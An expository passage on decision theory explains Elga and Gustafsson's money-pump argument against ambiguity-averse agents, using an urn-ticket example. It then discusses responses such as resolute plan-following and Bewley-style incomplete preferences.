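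- It likes known black at least as much as known red. It therefore likes unknown red at least as much as known red, because unknown red now pays when known black does. Before the news it preferred known red to unknown red, but after either piece of news it no longer does.
- It prefers known red to known black. It therefore prefers unknown black to known black. Before the news it preferred known black to unknown black, but after either piece of news it no longer does.

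Either way, the agent knows that it will lose one of its current preferences, whatever it learns. This happens to the cautious agent with a range from 0.4 to 0.6 if it updates every probability in its range.

| Ticket | Before the news | Colours match | Colours differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, known urn | \$50 | \$40 | \$40 |
| Red, unknown urn | \$40 | \$40 | \$40 |

Once the agent knows whether the two balls match in colour, its doubts about the unknown urn also apply to the known one. An agent with a single probability $r$ can't have this problem. It values the ticket on the known urn at $100r$ dollars if the colours match and $100(1-r)$ dollars if they differ, and these values average \$50, the same as before.

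A trader can use the lost preference to make the agent lose money. Suppose the agent holds the ticket for red from the known urn, which is worth \$49 after a \$1 fee.

1. The trader offers to let the agent keep the ticket and hear nothing, if it pays another \$1. That would leave it with something worth \$48.
2. If the agent refuses, it learns whether the colours match. The trader then offers to swap its ticket for one on red from the unknown urn, with no fee.
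3. After either piece of news, the agent values its own ticket at \$39 and the other at \$40, so it would accept the swap.
4. At the start, it foresees this. Refusing to pay means ending up with the ticket for the unknown urn, which it currently values at \$40. It prefers \$48, so it pays.

If the agent had refused every offer, it would have kept its original ticket and been a dollar better off whatever colours came up. In this example, the trader could have charged almost \$9.

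The argument also works against agents without foresight if the first offer is changed. Such an agent starts with the ticket for the unknown urn and an extra dollar, together worth \$41. It swaps both for the \$49 ticket, hears the news, and then swaps back to the ticket for the unknown urn without getting the dollar back.

### What the argument assumes

Earlier results covered narrower groups of agents. For example, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2009 that ambiguity-averse agents can choose dominated plans if they ignore how their preferences will change. They thought that agents with foresight would avoid this. Elga and Gustafsson don't assume any particular theory of ambiguity. Their agent has complete and transitive preferences before and after the news, doesn't change how it values outcomes, and knows what offers are coming. It would pay a small sum to get what it prefers.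 Once it learns something, it compares options only by their outcomes in the cases still possible.

In this situation the agent can refuse the information only by paying, and that payment is the loss. If it could refuse for free, it would keep its ticket and lose nothing. Its preferences would still be irrational if, as Gustafsson holds, one possible situation in which they lead to a loss is enough to make them so. But predicting how often a real agent would lose money requires knowing how often it faces news that it can't avoid for free.

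The cautious agent might instead listen to the news and stick to a plan. The best plan is to swap tickets if the colours match, which removes the fee, and to keep the known-urn ticket if they differ. Before the news, the agent values this plan at \$49.50. But if it then hears that the colours differ, it values its own ticket at \$39 and the other at \$40, so to follow the plan it has to keep the ticket it values less. Elga and Gustafsson mention this response only in their notes, where they cite philosophers who defend it and refer to Gustafsson's book for replies. Anyone who rejects Decision-Tree Separability can still reject their conclusion.

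Elga and Gustafsson's argument also doesn't directly cover agents that leave options unranked when the odds are unknown. In Truman Bewley's 1986 theory, an agent prefers one option to another only if it is better under every probability in the agent's range. With a range from 0.4 to 0.6, the ticket for the unknown urn is worth between \$40 and \$60, so the agent can't rank it against the ticket worth \$50. For such agents, Elga and Gustafsson rely on Gustafsson's separate argument for completeness.

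The trader's offers can't force this agent to pay. If the colours match, it prefers the ticket without the fee and swaps. If they differ, it can't rank the two tickets, so it is free to follow the plan and keep its own. Following the plan leaves it at least as well off as refusing everything, and better off if the colours match. Even if it swaps in both cases, it ends up with a ticket it can't rank against the \$48 one.

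An agent with a range of probabilities instead of a single belief state can therefore avoid losing money, but how it does so depends on whether it ranks all its options. If it always turns the range into a complete ranking, as the cautious agent does, it must sometimes follow a plan it no longer prefers to avoid losses. If it leaves some options unranked, a rule like Thornley's can protect it without overriding any preference.

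Both ways of avoiding loss require the agent to remember more than its current beliefs. An agent with a single, correctly updated belief doesn't need to remember how it reached that belief. The cautious agent has to remember its plan, and the agent with gaps has to remember what it has turned down. Two such agents could have the same range of probabilities and face the same offers, yet have good reason to choose differently.
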